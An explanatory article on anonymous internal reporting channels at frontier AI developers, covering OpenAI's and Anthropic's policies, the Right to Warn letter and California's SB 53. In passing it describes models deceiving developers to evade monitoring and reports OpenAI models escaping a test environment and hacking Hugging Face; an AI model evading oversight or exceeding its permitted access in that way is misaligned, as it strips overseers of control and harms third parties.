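# Anonymous noncompliance reporting channels at frontier AI developers

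## How AI developers came to have anonymous reporting channels

An anonymous noncompliance reporting channel lets staff report internally, without giving their names, that their company is breaking its own safety rules or the law. Several frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now have one. OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024. By May 2024, Anthropic had a process for reporting breaches of its main safety policy. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting process.

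### Basic concepts

An internal reporting channel is a company's procedure for receiving concerns about its own conduct. It usually consists of a phone line or web form and a small group of people who review the reports and decide whether to investigate. An employee could also tell a manager, but the manager may have made the decision the employee is concerned about, and will always know who raised the concern. A channel sends the concern to someone outside the employee's chain of command.

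A company loses control of a concern once someone reports it to a regulator, which can demand documents and impose penalties, or to a journalist, who can make it public. If the person reports it internally, the company decides whether the concern is justified and what to do about it, and outsiders may never hear of it. Many people who go to a regulator have already tried reporting internally. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, puts the share at 75% for successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2021, in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). That figure comes from financial regulation, and AIWI expects, but has not measured, a share at least as high in AI.

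The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, and the reporter depends on the recipient being unable to work out the name. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the name and promises to limit who else finds out, so the reporter relies on the recipient's discretion. Government bodies, as well as companies, can accept anonymous reports. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and recommended that a government office for AI whistleblowers do so.

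Until recently, much of what staff at an AI developer might want to report would have broken the company's own rules but no law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the oldest of the relevant company policies. Anthropic (2023) introduced it as a set of technical and organizational protocols for catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, either through deliberate misuse or by acting autonomously against its designers' intent. The first version matched levels of model capability with the safeguards required at each level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, and Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. OpenAI followed within months with its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on tracking and limiting severe risks from its models.

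Anthropic (2026) still calls the RSP a "voluntary framework", and a company that sets its own rules can fail to keep them. Noncompliance here means a company's failure to follow its own published safety policy or a law that binds it. Such failures can be mundane. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the policy's deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders would have had little chance of spotting either lapse, which is much of the reason for giving staff a way to report them.

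Besides the anonymous channel, Anthropic lists two ways for staff to raise safety concerns, an emergency alert system for incidents of harmful use and a general forum for suggesting improvements. It reserves the anonymous channel for potential violations of its commitments under the RSP.

### The first channels, 2023 to April 2024

Anthropic promised an anonymous reporting channel before it built one. The last procedural commitment in the first version of the RSP, dated September 19, 2023, was a noncompliance reporting policy that "should allow for anonymous feedback, with an appropriate reporting chain." Anthropic tied this commitment to reaching ASL-3 rather than to a calendar date. It defined ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of replicating on their own. The same document created the post of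 Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member responsible for seeing that the company carries out its commitments.

Anthropic set up the process before reaching that trigger. In May 2024, shortly before the AI Seoul Summit, it wrote that it had recently implemented a policy that let employees anonymously report concerns to the RSO about how the company was implementing the RSP. Anthropic was still developing its ASL-3 safeguards at the time. It kept the policy internal, and for the next year and a half outsiders could read only summaries of it.

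OpenAI's channel dates from the same spring. The company's board announced a whistleblower hotline in March 2024, along with other governance changes, at the close of an outside law firm's review of chief executive Sam Altman's brief removal the previous November. OpenAI (2026) says the Integrity Line opened in April 2024, and describes it as a round-the-clock service for employees who would rather not go to their manager, HR, Compliance or Legal. This is the company's own later account, but OpenAI was already citing the hotline to reporters in early June 2024.

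Both companies therefore had plans for anonymous channels before the public disputes of May to July 2024. Those disputes began over a different issue, OpenAI's limits on what people could say after leaving the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. Such a promise can restrict more speech than a confidentiality agreement, which covers only information the company has kept private. Under a non-disparagement agreement, a former employee may be unable to call the company's safety work inadequate, even based on public information. OpenAI's agreement lasted for life, and people who refused to sign it risked losing equity they had already earned.

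According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI threatened to claw back stock options from departing employees who did not cooperate, until Altman had to abandon the policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to cooperate. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. They write that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage and that the law would have given him little protection.

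The Integrity Line did nothing to solve this problem. An employee who reported a concern internally, got no satisfactory answer and resigned over it would still have faced the exit agreement. The agreements also weakened the threat of outside criticism, which is one of the few things that can push a company to take an internal report seriously.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

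The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers and limits of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. Without effective oversight, they said, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies that might be the source of the problem. They thought ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

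The signers asked companies to commit to four principles. The first was to drop non-disparagement terms for risk-related criticism and to stop using vested equity to punish it. The second was to set up a "verifiably anonymous process" that would let both current and former staff report concerns about risk to three recipients: the company's board, regulators, and an independent body with relevant expertise. The third was to support open criticism, so long as trade secrets stayed protected. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who went public with confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

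OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and said it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee that included board members. Axios reported that Google DeepMind did not immediately respond.

The hotline met only part of the request. It was anonymous, but the signers had asked for verifiable anonymity. They did not define the term, but the natural reading is that reporters should be able to check the protection themselves. The signers had also asked for a process open to former employees, whereas OpenAI describes the Integrity Line as a service for employees. The biggest difference was in who would receive the reports. Reports to the Integrity Line go to OpenAI's own staff, and some issues reach a committee of the board, whereas the letter had asked for reports to go to the board and to two recipients outside the company.

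In the letter's fourth principle, the signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public. OpenAI staff should therefore have tried the Integrity Line first only if it was adequate. It did not meet the letter's specification, so under the fourth principle they were still free to go public.

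### The SEC complaint and OpenAI's published policy

On July 14, 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had written to the SEC, the US securities regulator, about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, a summary of the Post's report, the whistleblowers alleged that workers could have faced penalties under the agreements for raising concerns with federal regulators. They also alleged that OpenAI had illegally required staff to waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation.

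A company spokesperson answered that OpenAI's whistleblower policy, which the public could not then read, protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The spokesperson also confirmed that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, a change that the Right to Warn signers had sought.

OpenAI published its internal reporting rules in October 2024 as the Raising Concerns Policy, about six months after it opened the reporting line. It was the first major AI company to make such rules public. AIWI connects the publication with the company's "scandals in 2024", and the text fits that explanation because it addresses the issue in the July complaint. It says that OpenAI does not prohibit anyone from reporting concerns to the SEC, other named federal agencies or any other public authority that enforces the law (OpenAI, 2024).

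In October 2024, Anthropic revised its commitments on anonymous reporting but did not release its internal reporting policy. Version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect from October 15, no longer made anonymous reporting depend on reaching ASL-3. Anthropic committed to maintain a process for staff to anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of potential noncompliance, and to protect reporters from retaliation. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. That promise came four months after the Right to Warn letter and closely resembles the letter's first principle, though Anthropic did not present it as a response.

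*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of companies' safety policies, gave Anthropic 90% for its "speak-up culture" and quoted these clauses to justify the score. The score measures the company's written commitments, and the RSP did not yet describe the procedure behind them.

### SB 53 and the revisions of 2026

For most of 2025, no other major developer followed OpenAI's example. That July, AIWI began the Publish Your Policies campaign, which gathered more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics.

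Meanwhile, California legislators had taken up the subject. In June 2025, a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which cited the Right to Warn letter in its discussion of whistleblowing. The report considered reporting channels, possibly anonymous, to a company's board or a government body. It also noted that protecting contractors and other third parties would strengthen accountability but cost developers more.

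Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. When it took effect in January 2026, it required large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process, which companies had previously offered by choice. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the set of workers eligible for the law's whistleblower protections. The law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks like those Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted voluntarily. This partly addressed the Right to Warn signers' complaint that existing law did not address the risks that worried them.

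Anthropic published its noncompliance reporting policy in December 2025. AIWI welcomed it as the second such publication by a major AI company and the first "without regulatory or scandal-driven pressure." The point about scandal is fair, but the claim about regulatory pressure is harder to accept, since SB 53 was due to take effect within weeks and AIWI itself had been campaigning for publication since July. AIWI also called the policy partial, because it covers only breaches of the RSP and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not released. At that point, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published only parts of their policies or none at all.

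Both companies revised their policies soon after the law took effect. On January 12, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had "recently revised" the Raising Concerns Policy. It gave no reason, but its announcement listed the California Attorney General's Office among the agencies to which employees may report. The 2024 policy had not named that office, and SB 53 protects disclosures to it, so the new law is the most likely cause of the revision.

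In February 2026, Anthropic released a revised reporting policy to its staff and replaced its RSP with a comprehensively rewritten version 3.0. It published the revised reporting policy on March 24. Anthropic said the changes were meant to align the policy with the new RSP, expand the reporting channels, and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations.

Neither company had announced a further revision of its reporting policy by July 2026. Anthropic amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times between April and July, and version 3.4, dated July 8, 2026, keeps the commitment to accept anonymous reports.

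## What the law requires of an internal channel

Anthropic wrote that commitment itself and could delete it from a later version. But SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to run an anonymous internal reporting process, regardless of its own policies. The requirement is in section 1107.1(e), which the act added to the California Labor Code. The clause is a couple of hundred words long, and much of its effect depends on definitions elsewhere in the act.

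### The duty in section 1107.1(e)

Under the section, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, every large frontier developer must give its covered employees "a reasonable internal process" for disclosing information to the company anonymously. Covered employees are, roughly, those who work on the risk of serious safety incidents.

The clause's only general standard of quality is "reasonable", which the legislature did not define. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, gives two examples of channels that could deter reporters. One is run by the company's in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company and not to the reporter. The other is overseen by an executive who could be the subject of a report. The act does not expressly forbid either arrangement, and it does not require an outside vendor, a published procedure or a confidentiality policy.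 A court would probably expect at least that staff can find the channel and use it without identifying themselves, but no court is known to have ruled on this.

Employees must be able to disclose *anonymously*, so a purely confidential channel would not be enough. But the act sets no technical standard for anonymity, and LawAI points out that it does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who wrote a report. The internal process must deliver reports only to the company, although the Right to Warn signers had wanted them to go to outside recipients too. Covered employees may also go to the California Attorney General or a federal authority.

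To use the channel, an employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates a reportable problem. A sincere belief can meet this test even if it turns out to be wrong. The act's ban on retaliation has a stricter test, "reasonable cause to believe", which also requires an adequate basis for the belief. LawAI identifies a gap between the two tests. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion is entitled to use the channel, but may have no claim under this section if the company identifies and punishes them.

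Employees can report two kinds of problem:

- **Danger:** the developer's activities present a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- **Violation:** the developer has violated Chapter 25.1 of the Business and Professions Code, which contains SB 53's transparency rules.

An employee can report a danger even if the company has broken no law. This goes further than California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5, which protects only reports of legal violations. An employee reporting a violation does not need to show that anyone was in danger.

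The violation category can include breaches of a company's own safety framework, because these can now break California law. Chapter 25.1 requires a large frontier developer to publish and comply with a safety framework, which the act calls a frontier AI framework. In 2024, Anthropic broke only a voluntary policy when it finished a round of evaluations three days late. If a developer's statutory framework contained the same deadline today, a covered employee could report a failure to meet it under section 1107.1(e). Chapter 25.1 also requires developers to publish transparency reports with new frontier models and to notify California's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents.

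#### Updates to the reporter and the board

The company must update the reporter monthly on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken in response to the report. To update an anonymous reporter, it needs a way to send messages without knowing who the reporter is, so a suggestion box or a one-way web form would not be enough.

The act regulates the investigation much less closely. It sets no deadline or minimum standard for one, and it does not expressly order the company to investigate, though its wording implies that the company will. A company could send a truthful update every month for a year reporting that nothing had changed. The reporter would still learn from those updates that the internal route had stalled, and could consider going to the Attorney General.

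At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. LawAI considers this the most important feature of the channel because it gives the board an overview of employees' concerns and lets it oversee the channel. The duty applies to "the disclosures and responses", so a count of reports would probably not satisfy it. It is less clear whether a summary would. A summary would give the board less to check, but full reports would show more people details that might identify the employee who wrote them.

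The company has no duty to share a report with an officer or director whom a covered employee has accused of wrongdoing, but it may still choose to do so. This exception concerns only the quarterly sharing. It does not stop an accused executive from receiving the report first or running the investigation, though a court might find such a process unreasonable.

#### Notice to staff

Section 1107.1(d) requires companies to give covered employees clear notice of their rights and responsibilities. This duty applies to all frontier developers, including those whose revenue is too low for the channel requirement. A company can comply by displaying a notice in every workplace at all times, giving new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically sending one to those who work remotely. Alternatively, it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure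 they all acknowledge it. *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) counts the reporting channel and the notice among the act's strengths, despite its wider criticism of the act.

A company that chooses the annual notice has to decide which employees are covered, or else send it to everyone.

### Who is a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The Labor Code part of SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

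- Someone accesses, modifies or steals a model's weights without authorization, causing death, bodily injury or property damage or loss. (Weights are the numerical parameters that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

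The full act, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also defines the same term more narrowly for the incidents that companies must report to the state. That definition counts a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The Labor Code definition, which governs the internal channel, also counts a theft that results in property loss.

The difference affects who can use the channel. On a broad reading described by LawAI, anyone with information-security duties could be covered, because protecting company data helps prevent the theft of model weights. That could include a substantial percentage of a developer's staff. On a narrow reading, the definition covers only the safety team, or only those members of it who handle catastrophic risks. A security engineer who guards the weights would be covered on the broad reading but perhaps not on the narrow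 one, and a salesperson would usually not be covered on either.

LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely covered, but that a court may have to decide. The text mostly supports this broad reading. It refers to addressing risk as well as assessing it, and the act directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. But legislators deliberately replaced "employee" with "covered employee" late in the drafting, and a court would be reluctant to read the new term as including nearly everyone.

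The statute's list of critical safety incidents determines who is a covered employee. Those employees can report a danger before any harm occurs, as long as it results from a catastrophic risk, and they can report a violation that has harmed nobody. Some accounts of the law instead treat the list as a list of what staff may report. Winshell does this in the San Francisco Public Press, and concludes that the law protects most warnings only after someone has been hurt.

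Employees outside the definition have no express right to the channel. LawAI argues that all employees can most likely use it to report violations of the law, because section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation to a colleague with authority to investigate. This is a good argument that the company could not lawfully punish an employee for such a report, but a weaker one that it must give every employee access. LawAI acknowledges that access for everyone "remains to be seen."

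### Catastrophic risk and three test cases

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a foundation model, or its use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a very large harm. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.) The harm is large enough if more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

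- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes several risks, including those from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and those from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The act does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

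#### A risk of 49 deaths

Suppose an evaluator at a large developer concludes that a new model could help someone release a pathogen that would kill 49 people. That harm would not meet the act's threshold, which is more than 50. LawAI uses the number 49 to show how high the threshold is.

In practice the evaluator might still be able to report the danger. The threshold combines deaths and serious injuries, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough. The definition also covers a foreseeable and material risk of harm above the threshold, even if the most likely number of victims is below it. Anyone whose best estimate is 49 deaths would usually also think 60 possible. The good-faith test is fairly lenient toward an employee whose honest belief is close to the threshold.

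The threshold could still discourage reporting. LawAI worries that employees cannot calculate the likely harm from a new kind of risk and will keep quiet if unsure whether it qualifies. It contrasts the threshold with New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. The single-incident condition is a bigger obstacle, because a model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents over a year might never meet the definition, even if the evaluator was certain of the total.

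#### A cyberattack directed by a human

Suppose an employee discovers that criminals are using the company's model to attack hospital networks. The criminals choose the targets and approve each step, and the damage could exceed $1 billion. This would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under the act, because the definition covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI reads the act as excluding attacks that a human directs, "no matter how large the scale."

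It is less clear whether an attack has meaningful oversight when a person picks the target and leaves an AI agent to work alone for several days. The act does not define meaningful oversight, so a court could find that the initial instruction was enough or that the rest of the attack was unsupervised. The danger could also qualify if the model escaped its user's control. An employee could instead report a violation if the company had promised in its safety framework to block this kind of misuse and failed to do so.

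In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That decision concerned the company's duty to notify the state, which depends largely on harm that has already happened. The test for the internal channel concerns future harm, so a covered employee who honestly believed that the escape revealed a danger of much greater harm could have reported it, even though the hack itself had not caused a catastrophe.

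#### A false statement about a safety framework

In the third case, a company announces that it completed every test its framework required before releasing a frontier model, but an employee knows that it skipped one. SB 53 prohibits a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its implementation of, or compliance with, its framework. The employee can report the announcement as a violation, and can also report the skipped test because the company has to comply with its framework.

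A company has a defense if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The employee does not have to determine whether that defense applies, and needs only an honest belief that what they know indicates a violation. The statement must still be *materially* false, so a harmless mistake in a date would probably not be a violation.

This is the easiest of the three cases to report, although it may involve the least danger. The employee can compare the announcement with the framework and the test records, without estimating how many people a model might kill. The channel's usefulness therefore depends partly on how specific the developer's framework is. Staff can identify a breach much more easily when the company has promised a named test by a fixed date than when it has promised only to take "appropriate" steps.

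### Which companies the law covers

A company must have the channel if it has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The operations include the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs).

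LawAI found only two publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI a large one. In news coverage, the law applied more widely. CalMatters (2025), for example, named Google alongside OpenAI as a company whose employees the law would protect. The two accounts are compatible because LawAI counted only companies publicly known to have passed the compute threshold, and most AI companies keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons. Google easily passes the revenue test and may well have passed the compute test, but outsiders cannot confirm the latter from published figures.

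Under the affiliate rule, an affiliate includes any company under common control. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, controls other companies with much higher revenue. If their revenue counts, xAI is probably a large frontier developer too.

#### Anthropic's position

New evidence in December 2026 indicated that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). A LessWrong post by backslashN, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), cites a clarification that this figure includes training after the initial run. SB 53 counts that computing too, so Anthropic's figure is comparable with the legal threshold.

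The disclosure does not exempt Anthropic from the law. A company with one model above the threshold is a frontier developer, and the definition does not end that status when its later models use less computation. The word "most" in the disclosure also allows for exceptions. A commenter on backslashN's post argued that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's larger models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations, though this was an outsider's estimate.

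Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company has recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expected the change to bring *more* Claude models under regulation, which also suggests that some are already covered. Anthropic probably meets the revenue threshold too. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Spending is not revenue, but a company that spends this much would be expected to earn far more than $500 million a year. Anthropic is therefore probably a large frontier developer, though its December statement does not settle this.

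For Anthropic's staff, the bigger effect may be on what they can report. The Labor Code's definition of catastrophic risk covers foundation models of any size, so a covered employee can report a danger from a small model as long as a bigger one makes the company a large frontier developer. But many of the duties in Chapter 25.1 apply only to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the company skipped a promised test on a smaller model, the employee might have no violation of SB 53 to report. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 could be below that threshold. Anthropic's own policy may still allow an employee to report the skipped test, but SB 53 may not require the company to accept the report.

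California may change the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether people outside a company can verify that the law covers it, which they often cannot do now. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists which companies to cover among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

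### How the clause changed during drafting

Anonymous reporting was in the bill months before most of its transparency rules. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, describes the March 27, 2025 draft, which already contained the monthly updates, the quarterly sharing with officers and directors, and the exception for those accused of wrongdoing. Legislators kept these procedures but changed nearly all the provisions that determine when they apply.

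| Feature | March 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that need a channel | Any developer that trained a model using at least $100 million of computing | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue |
| Who can use it | Any employee | Covered employees |
| What they can report | A "critical risk" | A danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of Chapter 25.1 |
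| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Cyberattacks | All, if the harm is large enough | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Updates to the reporter | Monthly | Monthly |
| Sharing with officers and directors | Quarterly | Quarterly |

Legislators also widened the channel by halving the casualty threshold and letting employees report violations of the bill's rules. Before July 2025, the bill contained few safety rules that a company could break. That month its author, Senator Scott Wiener, added public disclosure duties for the largest companies, which made the second change possible.

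Amendments between September 2 and 5 imposed the main restrictions on who could report by limiting the whistleblower provisions to employees in safety roles. Winshell reported that earlier drafts had also included contractors, board members and corporate officers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Another raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

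Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told Winshell that companies worried about bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. He thought more people might use the law unfairly if too many had access to its protections. This concern is reasonable for reports to outsiders but much less persuasive for an internal channel, where the information stays inside the company. Yet the act uses the same definition of covered employee for both kinds of report, so narrowing it also reduced the number of people with a right to the internal channel. When Winshell asked Wiener why the late amendments had been made, the senator said he could not recall the details.

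### Enforcement and official guidance

As of early December 2026, no California agency appears to have brought a case over an internal channel or published guidance on what makes one reasonable. SB 53 does not assign any agency to write rules for the channel. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the final version replaced that power with a requirement that the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature.

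The act's largest civil penalties, of up to $1 million, also do not directly cover the channel. They apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. They might cover the channel indirectly, because the framework must describe the company's internal governance practices. If a developer described its channel there and then failed to run it as described, the Attorney General could argue that the company had broken its framework. Employees can sue over violations of section 1107.1, and a successful plaintiff may recover attorney's fees.

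The state would also have difficulty discovering that a channel was failing. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymized totals of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. Those totals will not include reports made through a company's internal channel unless they also reached the Attorney General.

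### Similar duties in other laws

Section 301 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to set up procedures for employees to submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. This duty applies to an AI developer only if its shares are listed. Directors have a more direct role than under SB 53's quarterly updates because a board committee is responsible for the procedures. Employees in any role can use the procedures. But an employee who knew that a listed developer had skipped a safety test could not rely on this duty unless the matter also affected the developer's accounting or audits.

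The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires internal channels at private employers with 50 or more workers, regardless of how much computing they use to train AI models. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days, appoint an impartial person or department to follow it up, and give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. It must also keep the reporter's identity confidential. Each member state decides whether employers must accept anonymous reports. California's rules are stronger on anonymity and require more frequent updates, but they are less specific about who handles a report and how soon the employer must respond. The directive covers breaches of EU law in a set of listed areas, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act.

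New York and Illinois have followed California in regulating frontier AI, but of the three states' laws, only California's clearly requires developers to run an anonymous internal channel. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, describes the three states' laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Winshell reported that New York relies on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law protects them from retaliation but does not require developers to run an anonymous channel.

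Congress has not enacted an equivalent for AI developers, and federal action could weaken the California rule. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

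## What can be reported and who can report it

SB 53 sets a minimum for what a large developer's anonymous channel must accept. Beyond that, each company decides how to classify a concern, and the classification affects whether anyone investigates it. OpenAI accepts nearly all kinds of complaints through one line and sorts them afterwards. Anthropic has a dedicated process for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and handles other matters separately.

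### How OpenAI sorts concerns

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides concerns into two kinds. Misconduct breaks the law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangers health and safety at work. The company's examples include bribery, harassment and leaks to the media. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. An employee could therefore report a safeguard they thought was too weak, even if nobody had broken a rule.

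OpenAI's first example of an AI Safety Concern is "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework". But its examples of Misconduct include violations of law, and *intentional* violations of company policy, related to the safe development, testing or use of AI. An accidental breach of the framework is therefore an AI Safety Concern, while a deliberate one is Misconduct.

OpenAI has no such intent test for most of its other rules. An employee who carelessly breaks a records policy still commits Misconduct under the general definition, which covers any violation of company policy. A careless safety breach could also count under that definition, because the examples are not exhaustive. But OpenAI uses the word "intentional" in both the definition and the examples, which would be pointless if careless safety breaches counted anyway.

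Violations of law count as Misconduct even when they are unintentional, so a careless breach of the framework that OpenAI publishes under SB 53 could be Misconduct. An employee who reports that OpenAI broke a commitment in that framework may therefore not need to show intent.

The label matters because OpenAI investigates Misconduct, whereas it says its review of an AI Safety Concern is not a formal investigation. It also expects staff to discuss most safety concerns through normal business channels, although they can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. It asks people who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate, in which case disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong. This is reasonable advice when it is hard to judge how risky a model is. It is less helpful when the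 company has missed a requirement, because a decision to ignore a rule breaks that rule even if it was well reasoned.

### What Anthropic's process accepts

Anthropic's process accepts only reports of RSP noncompliance, and a broader Safety and Compliance policy covers other concerns. In December 2025, AIWI found the relationship between the company's policies "a bit confusing" and said it would seek clarification.

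The division causes a problem under SB 53, because Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, rather than the RSP to comply with that law (Anthropic, 2026). The compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than the RSP, including cyber offense, nuclear threats and harmful manipulation. The RSP's current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. GovAI noted that version 3.0 had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the RSP, along with its references to cyber operations.

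If Anthropic skipped a cyber-offense test that its compliance framework required, it could violate state law without breaching the RSP. If Anthropic is a large frontier developer, SB 53 entitles a covered employee to report that violation anonymously, so the company needs an anonymous channel for reports unrelated to the RSP. However, the only anonymous channel in its public summary is for RSP violations.

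### Which RSP commitments can still be broken

To report noncompliance, an employee has to identify a commitment the company may have broken. Before 2026, the most important one was Anthropic's promise to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready, which version 3.0 dropped. GovAI points out that the promise was never unconditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. But an employee who thought Anthropic was deploying a model too early could at least cite the promise, and the company would have needed the exception to justify the deployment.

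Anthropic now presents many of the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to adopting them on its own. One is security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing model weights. An employee who thinks Anthropic's security falls short of that standard has a safety concern but probably no breach to report. The same is true of most goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of planned safety improvements, which the company says are not hard commitments. Missing one of these goals is not noncompliance, but concealing the miss would be, because Anthropic promises to report whether it achieves each goal.

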